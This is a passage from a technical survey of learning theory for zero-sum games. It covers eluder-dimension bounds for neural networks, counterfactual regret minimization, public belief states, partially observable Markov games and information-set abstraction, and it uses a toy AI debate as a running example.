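The learner explores with policies drawn from $q$ and returns one drawn from $p$. The coefficient is the exploitability the learner has to accept, for the worst reference model $\overline M$, because some models look almost the same as $\overline M$ under $q$. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced the single-agent version. In the game with one winning debate, the coefficient stays close to 1 until $\alpha^2$ falls to about $10^{-8}$, because no $q$ can give every debate a higher probability than that.

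After $T$ episodes, some algorithm achieves an expected exploitability of about $\mathrm{dec}_\alpha(\mathcal M)$ with $\alpha=\sqrt{\log|\mathcal M|/T}$. No algorithm can guarantee less in the worst case than about $\mathrm{dec}_\alpha(\mathcal M)$ with $\alpha$ set to the smaller value that satisfies $\mathrm{dec}_\alpha(\mathcal M)\approx\alpha^2T$. Both bounds hold up to constants and logarithmic factors.

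In a one-shot game where the two players have $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions, the general upper bound for learning a coarse correlated equilibrium is $(A_1+A_2)\log|\mathcal M|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the lower bound is $(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon$. With ten actions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\log|\mathcal M|$ is about 100, so the bounds are 200,000 and 200 rounds. A more careful analysis gives the optimal bound of $(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$, or 2,000 rounds.

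Part of this gap is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of zero-sum games with identical payoffs and identical distances between models. One class needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and the other about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so no measure based only on payoffs and these distances can give the correct number of rounds for both. For a single agent and a class with small log-size, the coefficient determines the number of samples up to logarithms. In a game, however, the learner never observes exploitability, because it sees what two policies earn against each other but not what a best response would earn. Foster and colleagues prove that learning an equilibrium is equivalent to a single-agent problem in which the learner doesn't observe its rewards.

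### Eluder dimension of neural networks

The eluder dimension is small for some nonlinear classes. Suppose a judge's probability of choosing the first debater is a logistic function of a sum of argument strengths, and the sum stays between −3 and 3. The slope of the logistic function then lies between 0.045 and 0.25. Li and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest, so it is about 31 times the bound for linear functions. They also show that the parity functions of $d$ bits have eluder dimension at most $d$, although representing them as increasing functions of linear features requires at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features.

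Networks are different. A ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0,\theta\cdot x+b)$, which is flat wherever $\theta\cdot x+b$ is negative. For inputs of length at most 1 and $\|\theta\|^2+b^2\le R^2$, Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of this single neuron is at least

$$\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}.$$

To see why, take $R=2$ and a set of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most $1-\varepsilon$. For each vector $u$, the neuron $\max(0,\,u\cdot x-(1-\varepsilon))$ outputs $\varepsilon$ at $u$ and 0 at every other vector in the set. This recreates the game with one winning debate. The unit sphere can hold at least $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ such vectors, so with $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, a function with 21 parameters allows $10^{10}$ possible surprises. The Bellman-eluder dimension is no smaller, because each neuron's best action is the point where it differs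 from zero.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ on the eluder dimension of one-layer networks. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) substitutes this lower bound into the usual regret bound $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm E}T}$, where $d_{\mathrm E}$ is the eluder dimension at scale $1/T$. Since $d_{\mathrm E}$ grows at least like $T^{d-1}$, the regret bound is no better than the trivial bound $T$ when $d\ge2$.

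Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Dong and colleagues also show that when the reward is an unknown one-layer ReLU network, every algorithm needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ samples in the worst case to find the global maximum. Optimism can also make an easy problem hard. In another of their examples, the true reward is linear and noiseless, so a learner that used a linear class could identify it from $d$ well-chosen trials. But if the learner's class contains two-layer networks of width $d$, the standard optimistic algorithm needs exponentially many trials, because it keeps testing directions in which some network predicts a narrow peak, and each test rules out only a tiny part of the class.

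Their own algorithm drops optimism. It takes the action that its current model rates highest, and trains the model to predict the reward's value, slope and curvature. With deterministic rewards, it reaches an approximate local maximum using a number of samples that depends on the complexity of the model class but not on the dimension of the actions. This kind of guarantee would be limited in a game, because exploitability includes gains from switching to a completely different policy, while a local maximum rules out only gains from small changes.

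These results show that bounds based on the eluder dimension can't explain why neural networks succeed at games such as Stratego, but they don't show that networks learn slowly in practice. In the hard cases, the reward is flat almost everywhere, so the learner's observations don't indicate where the maximum is. The problem is easier when a judge gives partial credit to arguments far from the best one, even if the same network class could also represent the hard cases.

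### Searching the confidence set

All these bounds count episodes and leave out the computation between them. If each of the 80 strengths in the toy debate can take ten values, the class has $10^{80}$ members. The sample bound depends on the natural logarithm of this number, about 184, but a learner could not feasibly check all the members one by one, even for a single episode.

Checking a single linear candidate is easy because finding the best fit in the helper class is a least-squares problem. The hard part is finding the candidate with the highest starting value among those that pass. The targets for each step contain the values of matrix games at the next step, so the constraints link all the steps and are generally not convex. Xie and colleagues avoid this search by working backward one step at a time, which is efficient but relies on closure. Huang and colleagues write that optimism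 at the initial state alone "trades computational efficiency for better sample complexity".

In October 2021, *The Power of Exploiter* called efficient computation with general function classes an open problem, even for a single agent. Special cases have seen progress since then. The 2026 algorithm described earlier is efficient for linear Bellman-complete problems with deterministic transitions, but it is designed for a single decision-maker and does not solve the minimax problems above.

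In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) return to general function classes in games and require the max-player to do well even if the transition probabilities differ somewhat from those in the training data. Their algorithm still picks the most optimistic function from a global confidence set, so the search problem remains. Their guarantees for general classes depend on further assumptions about coverage and estimation, but they prove complete results for tabular, linear and some kernel classes. Without uncertainty about the transitions, they recover the familiar $\sqrt K$ regret and do not claim to improve it.

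Their regret is also a weaker measure than exploitability, because it compares the equilibrium value with the payoff when the two learned policies play each other. In matching pennies, if one player always shows heads and the other always guesses heads, the payoff is 1 and the equilibrium value is 0.5. The regret is then −0.5 per episode, although the exploitability of the pair is 1, the largest possible. Zhou and Wei state that low regret of this kind does not certify an approximate Nash equilibrium.

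## Why hidden information breaks the Markov game results

In a Markov game both players see the current state, so each state has an equilibrium value that a learner can store and back up from one step to the next. The guarantees for Markov games depend on these values. A player who lacks some information must instead choose an action at an information set, where the action's value depends on the opponent's earlier, unobserved behavior.

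### A guessing game

Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, and player 2 guesses which. Player 1 pays 2 for a correct guess of heads, 1 for a correct guess of tails and nothing for a wrong guess. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 picks heads and $q$ the probability that player 2 guesses heads.

Guessing heads earns player 2 an average of $2p$, and guessing tails earns $1-p$. Player 1 minimizes the larger amount by choosing $p=1/3$, which makes both guesses worth $2/3$. Player 1 loses an average of $2q$ by picking heads and $1-q$ by picking tails. Player 2 maximizes the smaller loss by choosing $q=1/3$.

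Suppose a learner has the exact equilibrium values at player 2's information set. Guessing heads and guessing tails are both worth $2/3$, so the values give no reason to prefer one $q$ over another. But only $q=1/3$ guarantees player 2 a payoff of $2/3$. If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 can pick tails and pay nothing. If player 2 guesses evenly, player 1 can pick tails and pay 0.5.

Looking ahead doesn't help player 1 either, because both of its choices lead to positions worth $-2/3$ to it in equilibrium. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, make the same point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes. In equilibrium, players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, yet every action is worth zero. Brown and colleagues conclude that choosing moves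 by looking ahead to estimated values, as AlphaZero does in Go, chess and shogi, is unsound when information is hidden.

Away from equilibrium, one guess has a higher value than the other, but which one depends on player 1's strategy. At $p=1/2$, guessing heads is worth 1 and guessing tails is worth 0.5. If player 1 switches to always picking tails, heads is worth 0 and tails is worth 1.

Because each player makes only one choice, one could also write this game as a single simultaneous move with a two-by-two payoff matrix, and any method for Markov games would then solve it. In a longer game with hidden information, a single "move" would have to be a complete plan that names an action for every information set. A player with ten information sets and ten actions at each has $10^{10}$ such plans.

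### One Bellman equation per opponent

The Bellman operators for Markov games use transition probabilities that belong to the game. To write a similar equation for player 2's information set $I$, let $\pi^{\mu}(h)$ be the probability that chance and player 1's policy $\mu$ lead to history $h$, leaving out player 2's own choices. Let $u^{\mu,\nu}(h,b)$ be player 2's expected payoff if it takes action $b$ after $h$ and the players then follow $\mu$ and $\nu$. The value of $b$ at $I$ is

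$$Q^{\mu,\nu}(I,b)=\sum_{h\in I}\frac{\pi^{\mu}(h)}{\sum_{h'\in I}\pi^{\mu}(h')}\,u^{\mu,\nu}(h,b).$$

Player 2's own choices cancel out of the fraction because, under perfect recall, they are the same for every history in $I$, but Player 1's earlier choices remain. In the guessing game, the fractions are $p$ and $1-p$.

If player 1's policy $\mu$ were fixed, player 2 would face an ordinary single-agent problem with information sets as states, which has a Bellman equation. But the equation depends on $\mu$, and solving it gives a best response to that $\mu$, which need not be an equilibrium policy. The Nash operator can't replace this equation because it solves a matrix game between the players' current moves. In the guessing game, player 1 has already moved when player 2 guesses, and maximizing over player 2's guesses gives only a best reply to a particular $p$.

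So Bellman completeness has no direct counterpart on information sets. Closing a class under the backups for every opponent policy can require as many parameters as a table. Suppose player 1 hides one of $n$ objects and player 2 earns 1 for guessing which. If player 1 hides object $i$ with probability $p_i$, then guessing $i$ has value $p_i$. As player 1's policy varies, the vectors $(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ span all $n$ dimensions, so a linear class that can represent them all needs $n$ features, as many as the table has entries.

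### Counterfactual values

Leaving out the denominator gives the counterfactual value,

$$v^{\mu,\nu}(I,b)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi^{\mu}(h)\,u^{\mu,\nu}(h,b),$$

which is the value of a move at an information set, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. In the guessing game player 2 always gets to guess, so the counterfactual values are $2p$ and $1-p$. If chance canceled nine games out of ten before the guess, they would be $0.2p$ and $0.1(1-p)$.

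With this weighting, gains at different information sets add up to the gain in the whole game. Let $v(I)$ be the average of $v(I,b)$ over the actions that $\nu$ would take at $I$. If player 2 switches from $\nu$ to $\nu'$, its payoff changes by

$$\sum_I x_{\nu'}(I)\sum_b\nu'(b\mid I)\,\big[v^{\mu,\nu}(I,b)-v^{\mu,\nu}(I)\big],$$

where $x_{\nu'}(I)$ is the probability that player 2's own choices under $\nu'$ allow play to reach $I$. This probability is between 0 and 1. Summing over $T$ rounds therefore bounds player 2's regret:

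$$R_2\ \le\ \sum_I\max\Big\{0,\ \max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v^t(I,b)-v^t(I)\big]\Big\}.$$

Each term concerns one information set, so a player can run a separate small learner at each one. If all the learners keep their regret low, the average policies approach an equilibrium. This method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Brown and colleagues call it the most popular equilibrium-finding algorithm for games with imperfect information.

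Regret matching is a simple local rule in which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, counting negative regret as zero. Suppose both players in the guessing game randomize evenly in the first round and then follow this rule. Guessing heads is worth 1 in the first round. It is worth 0 in the next five rounds, because player 1 always picks tails, and 1.6 in the seventh, when player 1 picks heads with probability 0.8.

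Regret matching works despite these jumps because its guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs. Training a function to predict the value of guessing heads is harder, since the input never changes while the target goes from 1 to 0 to 1.6. The regret bound also has a term for every information set, so without further assumptions it still grows with the number of information sets.

### Public beliefs as states

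The target moves because the input leaves out the opponent's policy. ReBeL, Brown and colleagues' algorithm, includes the relevant part of that policy in its input. They explain the idea with a card game in which each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for every card it might hold, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards.

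This version is strategically the same as the original, but neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Each of its states is a public belief state, which consists of what both players have observed and a probability for every piece of private information that either might have. In the card game, a state contains 104 probabilities, and an announcement contains another 156. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique equilibrium value, so a recursion over states works again.

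In the guessing game the public belief state after player 1's choice is just $p$, and its value to player 2 is

$$V(p)=\max(2p,\,1-p).$$

Player 1's announcement is also $p$. Minimizing $V$ gives $p=1/3$, the policy that could not be recovered from the values at the information set. Completeness can be defined here too, but linear functions of the beliefs don't satisfy it, because the maximum of the linear functions $2p$ and $1-p$ has a kink at $1/3$.

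Player 2's policy requires more care, because if a computation returns $p=0.334$ instead of exactly $1/3$, player 2's best reply is always to guess heads, and player 1 can exploit this by picking tails. ReBeL searches a few moves ahead by running many iterations of CFR. During play, it picks one iteration at random and acts on the beliefs from it.

To see why this works, let $\bar q$ be the share of iterations in which player 2's best reply is heads. Player 2 always replies optimally, so player 1's average loss is at least $2/3$. Player 1's average regret goes to zero, so always playing heads or always playing tails would not have made its average loss noticeably smaller. The average losses from these two fixed choices are $2\bar q$ and $1-\bar q$, so both must be at least about $2/3$, which is possible only near $\bar q=1/3$.

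At the edge of its search, ReBeL uses a network that takes in the beliefs and returns a value for each piece of private information. These values are counterfactual values divided by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. Brown and colleagues prove that with $T$ iterations per search and an idealized approximator that stores the latest value for each belief state it has sampled, the values are off by at most $C/\sqrt T$, where $C$ depends on the game. A second theorem covers play with a network whose error is at most $\delta$. As printed, it puts the policy within $\delta C_1+\delta C_2/\sqrt T$ of equilibrium. The second $\delta$ looks like a mistake, because it would mean that a perfect network gives an exact equilibrium after one iteration, when the players may still be choosing actions uniformly at random.

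Neither theorem bounds the number of games needed for training. An approximator that stores each belief state separately is still a kind of table, and there are infinitely many belief states. ReBeL's input grows with the number of private possibilities in a given public situation, though it doesn't have to list every history. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible hands, so the beliefs take 2,652 numbers. Brown and colleagues call the method intractable for Recon Chess, where players share very little knowledge. If each debater could write a private note of 100 tokens, the belief vector would have about $10^{470}$ entries.

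### Observations that reveal the state

A different approach assumes that the secrets concern a hidden state with a limited number of values. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, study games whose hidden state changes with both players' actions, while each player sees only its own observations. Let $S$ be the number of hidden states, $O$ the number of joint observations and $A$ the number of joint actions. At each step $h$, the emission matrix $\mathbb O_h$ has a column for every hidden state, containing the probabilities of all joint observations in that state. The game is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if

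$$\min_h\ \sigma_S(\mathbb O_h)\ \ge\ \alpha>0,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the $S$-th largest singular value. Under this condition, two different mixtures of hidden states never produce the same distribution of observations. Suppose there are two hidden states and the players see a hint that is right 60% of the time. The matrix has entries 0.6 and 0.4, its singular values are 1 and 0.2, and $\alpha=0.2$. If the hint were right only half the time, $\alpha$ would be 0 and the condition would fail.

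The condition applies to the players' combined observations. The guessing game satisfies it with $\alpha=1$ because player 1 knows which side it picked, even though player 2 sees nothing. A learner that controls both players can use both sets of observations to learn how the game works, while the policies it computes for player 2 still do not depend on the coin.

In each episode, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps every model of the game whose likelihood on past data is close to the maximum. For each combination of deterministic policies, it computes each player's highest value under any of these models. It then treats the results as one large matrix game and plays an equilibrium of it. With high probability, the largest gain available to either player, summed over $K$ episodes, is at most of order

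$$\frac{S^2AO}{\alpha^2}\sqrt{K\,(S^2A+SO)}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(H),$$

up to logarithms. The number of episodes needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is therefore about

$$\frac{S^4A^2O^2\,(S^2A+SO)}{\alpha^4\varepsilon^2}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(H).$$

This bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps and does not include the number of histories. With two observations and two actions per step, there are $4^{19}$, or about $2.7\times10^{11}$, possible histories before the last of 20 steps. The bound also depends on the quality of the observations. Hints that are right 60% of the time make it $1/0.2^4=625$ times as large as it would be with observations that reveal the state exactly.

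If there are fewer observations than hidden states, a single observation can never satisfy the condition. In that case, Liu and colleagues require the condition to hold for the observations from $m$ consecutive steps taken together. The learner has to try random actions during those steps, so the bound grows exponentially in $m$, though $m$ can often be as small as the logarithm of $S$.

Any game in the usual tree form fits the one-step condition with $\alpha=1$, but the hidden states are then pairs of information sets, one for each player. The bound therefore depends on the product $XY$ of the players' numbers of information sets, whereas the tabular bound depends on their sum. With ten information sets and two actions for each player, the bound is $8\times10^{17}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes before the factor for $H$, compared with $40/\varepsilon^2$ for the tabular bound. Liu and colleagues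 suggest that an analysis using the structure of trees might reduce the larger bound.

Computation is also a problem, because the number of deterministic policies can be doubly exponential in the length of the game. They state that the algorithm is computationally inefficient in general.

A learner that controls only one player can fail completely. In one construction, a coin flip puts the game in one of two halves, and at the end the opponent has to choose the action that fits the half. At each step the learner picks one of two rooms, one of which reveals the half to the opponent. The learner always knows the half, but it doesn't know which rooms are informative, because only the opponent's observations differ. It has to find a path that avoids the informative rooms, among exponentially many paths, by trial and error. For games of size proportional to $L$, its total shortfall from the equilibrium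 value over $K$ episodes is at least of order $\min(2^L,K)$ with probability at least one half. This holds even though $\alpha=1$ and the learner knows the opponent's policy, which never changes.

If the learner can see the opponent's observations and actions after each episode, as in a replay, the $\sqrt K$ bound holds again, but only under the one-step condition. If the revealing observations can take two steps to appear, an opponent can prevent them by repeating an action, and replays don't help.

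### Posterior sampling with a shared history

*Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search over all plausible models with random sampling. In each episode, the main player draws a model with probability proportional to the product of its prior probability, a power of its likelihood on past data, and $e^{\gamma V^\star}$, where $V^\star$ is the model's equilibrium value. The last factor favors optimistic models. The main player then plays that model's equilibrium policy. An exploiter like the one in Golf_with_Exploiter responds to this policy using a second draw, which favors models in which the policy does badly.

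If the true model is one of a finite list of $N$ candidates with equal prior probabilities, the expected total exploitability over $T$ episodes is at most

$$12\sqrt{2\,d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\,HT\log N},$$

once $T$ is large enough. The generalized eluder coefficient $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ measures how badly a model that fits past data can predict the value of new policies. The theorem requires realizability of the model but not Bellman completeness, because a model of the whole game determines the value of any pair of policies without backing up separate value estimates.

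For weakly revealing games, $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ is at most of order $H^3O^3A_1^2A_2^2S^2/\alpha^2$ up to logarithms, where the players have $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions. This bound does not grow with the number of histories either. For a fixed list of models, the number of episodes grows only as $1/\alpha^2$.

However, the result covers a narrower kind of hidden information. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, both players choose their actions based on the same history, which contains all observations and both players' past actions. The state can be hidden, but neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Under this model, player 2 in the sequential guessing game would see player 1's choice before guessing. The shared history is also why their $\sqrt T$ bound against an opponent the learner doesn't control is consistent with the exponential lower bound, which depends on observations that only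 the opponent sees.

This model would fit a debate in which both sides see every statement and only the judge's state of mind is hidden. But if each action is a 100-token statement, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both about $10^{470}$.

### Opponents who adapt

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) allows both players to have private observations and the opponent to respond to the learner's last $m$ policies. Policy regret, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora used for Markov games, compares the learner with the best fixed policy, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy.

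Every change of policy costs the learner $m-1$ warm-up episodes while the opponent adjusts, so the algorithm changes policy rarely. It picks the most promising policy under any model that fits the data and keeps it for up to $2^e$ episodes in epoch $e$. It stops early if the new data contradict the model that made the policy look good. Policy regret is then at most of order

$$H\sqrt{H\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

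up to logarithms and problem-dependent constants. Here $d_E$ is an eluder dimension for prediction errors about the game and the opponent, and $\beta_T$ reflects the size of the model class. Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_ET}$, so the dependence on $d_E$ and $T$ is the best possible up to logarithms. The lower bound comes from an ordinary slot-machine problem in which the observations reveal the state, so it does not measure the cost of hidden information.

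Whether the upper bound depends on the number of histories comes down to $d_E$. In the general formulation, a state includes both players' complete histories. The explicit bounds on $d_E$ assume instead that both players' policies use only a short window of recent observations, of length set by a parameter $\kappa$. For a table, $d_E$ is then of order

$$H\big(S^2A_1A_2O_1^{\kappa}O_2^{\kappa}+d_{\mathrm{adv}}A_2\big),$$

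where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the players' numbers of observations and $d_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the number of features in a linear model of the opponent's response. The length of the game no longer appears in an exponent, but the players have to forget most of what has happened.

Low policy regret also does not imply low exploitability, since a weak opponent may never expose the learner's mistakes. A best-responding opponent would expose them, but best responses can change abruptly, and Arora assumes that the opponent's response changes smoothly with the learner's policy. In a simultaneous version of the guessing game, for example, player 1's best response jumps from always heads to always tails as $q$ passes $1/3$.

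### Shared information and simple structure

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) looks for algorithms that also run in reasonable time. It divides each player's knowledge into common information, which all players have, and private information. As in the referee's version of the card game, one can then use only the common information to choose a rule that assigns action probabilities to each piece of private information. Without any sharing, a player's private information is its entire history. If the players reveal everything to each other after one step, it is just the player's latest observation, however long the game has lasted.

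Common information also grows with every step, so Liu and Zhang approximate it, for instance by keeping only its most recent part. This works if the game is observable, meaning that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to noticeably different observations, a condition similar to weakly revealing. For several standard forms of sharing, the time and the number of samples are then quasi-polynomial, roughly $n^{\log n}$ for a game of size $n$. This avoids the exponential growth in the number of full histories, but with base-2 logarithms and $n=1000$ it is still about $10^{30}$, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. Liu and Zhang also prove hardness results to justify assuming both sharing and observability.

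The sharing here is part of the game, and the players' policies depend on it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the learner can see the hidden states only during training. For observable games, this reduces the number of samples to a polynomial, but the computing time remains quasi-polynomial.

They also show that a common shortcut, training a teacher that sees the state and then a student that imitates it, can fail even for a single agent. An opponent can add to the problem, as in the guessing game. A teacher who sees the coin always guesses correctly, so player 1 learns to pick tails and so loses 1 instead of 2. A student who copies the teacher without seeing the coin learns to always guess tails, and earns nothing once player 1 switches to heads.

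*On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (Altabaa and Yang, 2024) uses a graph to show which variables in the game directly affect which others, including what each player knows when it moves, instead of fixing a particular pattern of sharing. It then looks for the smallest set of variables, hidden or observed, such that past observations affect future ones only through this set. The bound on the number of samples depends on how many combinations of values these variables can take, provided that the observations carry enough information about them. In a standard partially observable Markov game, this set is the hidden state.

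In the toy debate with additive strengths, suppose every strength is a multiple of $1/80$. The verdict then depends only on a running score, the first debater's total minus the second's, which has at most 81 possible values. This score separates past from future even though there are $10^8$ transcripts. Rebuttals make the separating set larger, because the judge has to remember which claims are still unanswered. If the judge might connect any sentence with any earlier one, the set could be the whole transcript, and the bound would again grow with the number of histories. Even when the set is small, Altabaa and Yang's bound limits only the number of samples needed, and Liu and Zhang note that the algorithm relies on computationally intractable steps.

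## Linear features and groupings of information sets

Designers of poker programs have long avoided the full table by merging similar information sets and solving the resulting smaller game. Such a grouping, called an abstraction, is the simplest form of function approximation, because all information sets in a group share the same estimates and policy. In a linear model, an abstraction has one feature per group, equal to 1 for information sets in the group and 0 for all others. Regression allows features that vary more gradually. Both approaches have guarantees, but most of these still depend on the sum of errors over all information sets.

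### Grouping makes players forget

In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) use a simplified poker game to explain the main difficulty. Each player rolls a private die, bets, rolls a second die and bets again. If nobody folds, the higher total wins. In the second round, a player who rolled 1 and then 5 is in the same position as one who rolled 4 and then 2, because only the total matters from then on. Merging all second-round information sets with the same total and the same bets reduces the table from 2,610 entries to 860.

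In the merged game, however, the players no longer have perfect recall. A player who could tell a 1 from a 4 in the first round can't in the second. Suppose the player always raises with a 4, but only half the time with a 1. Its own probability of reaching the merged information set after a raise is then 1 with a 4 and 0.5 with a 1, but the proofs for perfect recall require the two to be equal. Without that condition, low regret at every information set no longer implies low regret in the whole game. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that, with imperfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee itself a given payoff is NP-complete.

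Lanctot and colleagues also give a game in which counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) gets stuck. It has four equally likely deals, in two pairs. Player 1 learns which pair the deal belongs to, and either passes for a payoff of 0 or continues. Player 2 sees the exact deal. In one deal of each pair, player 2's best move is to end the game, and player 1 loses an amount between 0 and 1, say 0.2. In the other deal, player 2 lets player 1 choose left or right. Player 1 wins 1 by choosing left in the first pair or right in the second, and loses 1 otherwise, but by then it has forgotten which pair was dealt.

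The regrets for left and right cancel, so player 1 keeps choosing between them at random. Continuing then loses 0.1 on average, so player 1 always passes. A player who passed in the first pair, continued in the second, and always chose right would earn $(1-0.2)/4=0.2$ per game. CFR's policy stays the same however long it runs, so its average regret never falls.

### When merging is safe

Lanctot and colleagues prove that CFR does work if the merged information sets are similar enough. For any two information sets in the same group, one must be able to pair up the complete plays that pass through them so that four conditions hold:

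1. The payoffs of paired plays are proportional, with a factor $k$.
2. The chance probabilities of paired plays are proportional, with a factor $\ell$.
3. In the merged game, the opponent passes through the same information sets and takes the same actions in both plays.
4. From the merged information set onward, the player also passes through the same information sets and takes the same actions in both.

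The dice game satisfies all four with $k=\ell=1$. In any such "well-formed" game, the player's average regret after $T$ iterations, measured in the original game, is at most

$$\frac{\Delta K\sqrt A}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $A$ is the largest number of actions, and $K$ adds up the largest value of $k\ell$ in each group. If all the factors are 1, $K$ is just the number of groups.

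A second theorem allows paired payoffs to differ by up to $\delta$ after scaling. If the chance probabilities match exactly, the bound grows by $\delta$ for each original information set, or $X\delta$ in total. In the toy debate, the first debater has about a million information sets, so $\delta$ would have to be about $10^{-7}$ to keep this term to 0.1. Lanctot and colleagues tested the theorem on a version of the dice game with slightly distorted payoffs. Regret increased with the distortion, as the theorem predicts, but the bound was very loose.

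The third condition is much easier to meet for private dice than for public statements. Suppose the verdict in the toy debate depends only on a running score, and we merge all transcripts with the same score at the same turn. This merge is harmless, because the score is all either debater needs to know. But two transcripts in the same group usually contain different statements by the opponent, which violates the third condition, so the theorem does not cover this grouping.

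Experiments also suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players can't see each other's moves, and they learn that a square is taken only by trying it. Letting players forget the order of their successful moves cut the table by 87%, but regret was slightly higher and stayed so with more iterations. In the dice-bidding game Bluff, remembering only the last eight bids cut the table by 85%, from 705 million entries to 108 million, and regret was only slightly higher after millions of iterations. Both groupings violate the third condition. However, the game in which CFR gets stuck also violates it, so one can't simply drop the condition.

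Kroer and Sandholm later proved bounds for a broader class of groupings in which chance probabilities need only be similar. Their bounds apply to any equilibrium of the merged game, whichever algorithm computes it, whereas the theorems of Lanctot and colleagues cover only strategies that come from CFR.

### Why a finer grouping can be worse

Merging information sets can mislead even when no player forgets anything. Suppose both players see a coin land. Player 1 can decline to play and get 0. Otherwise, both players name a side at the same time. Player 1 wins 1 if it names the correct side and player 2 doesn't, and loses 0.5 in all other cases. Since player 2 has seen the coin and can name the correct side, player 1 should decline.

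Solving two simplified versions of the game gives player 1 different policies. In the coarser version, neither player can distinguish heads from tails. If both name a side at random, player 1 wins a quarter of the time and loses 0.125 on average, so it still declines. In the finer version, only player 1 can see the coin. Player 1 always names the correct side while player 2 guesses, so player 1 earns 0.25 on average. If player 1 uses this policy in the real game, it loses 0.5 every time.

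| Who can see the coin in the solved game | Player 1's equilibrium policy | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | decline | 0.25 |
| player 1 only | always name the coin correctly | 0.75 |
| both players | decline | 0 |

The exploitability of 0.25 in the first row comes entirely from player 2, whose guesses player 1 can exploit. In the second row, player 1's policy adds another 0.5. The extra information lets player 1 exploit a weakness that only the simplified opponent has.

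This can't happen if the opponent keeps all its information. Player 1 then looks for the policy with the best worst case in the real game, and a finer grouping only gives that player more policies to choose from. But solving such a game requires the opponent's full table, which abstraction is meant to avoid.

Waugh and others described these pathologies in 2009. Waugh, Morrill and colleagues later wrote in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* that the pathologies do not seem to matter much in the large games people want to solve. They also warned that a grouping tailored to the equilibrium may leave out situations that never occur in optimal play but can be necessary for punishing bad play.

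### Regression in place of a table

Waugh and colleagues' own method, regression CFR, learns the grouping during play. It describes each information set $I$ and action $a$ by a feature vector $\varphi(I,a)$. Each iteration has three steps:

1. A regression on all the data so far predicts the average regret for each action. Multiplying the prediction by the number of iterations gives an estimate of the total regret.
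2. At every information set, the player applies regret matching to the estimated total regrets.
3. The algorithm calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the current policy, in terms of counterfactual values, and adds these numbers to the data.

Ordinary abstraction is the special case in which each group has a single feature. The regression then returns the group's average regret for each action, and the method reduces to CFR on the merged game. With other features, similar situations can influence each other without having to share a policy.

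Suppose that at every iteration and every information set, the estimated total regrets are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, in Euclidean distance. With the largest payoff scaled to 1, the regret of a player with $X$ information sets is at most

$$X\sqrt{TA+2T\epsilon}.$$

If $\epsilon$ stays fixed while $T$ grows, average regret goes to zero and the average policies approach an equilibrium. Keeping $\epsilon$ fixed is demanding because total regrets can grow in proportion to $T$, so the relative error has to shrink. If the error in the average regret stays at $e=\epsilon/T$, the bound on average regret levels off at $X\sqrt{2e}$.

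Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 468 information sets per player. With $e=0.001$, the bound levels off at about 21, although no player can win more than 1. $e$ would have to be about $2\times10^{-8}$ to bring the bound down to 0.1.

The bound is so large partly because it treats every information set as equally important. Counterfactual values include the probability that chance and the opponent lead to an information set. For a fixed plan of the player's, these probabilities sum to at most 1 at each step. If the average regret at each information set were at most $e$ times this probability, the average regret in a game with $H$ steps would be at most $He$, however many information sets there were. A regression that minimizes the average squared error doesn't guarantee such a bound at every information set, because its error can be tiny on average but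 large at an information set that the opponent can steer toward.

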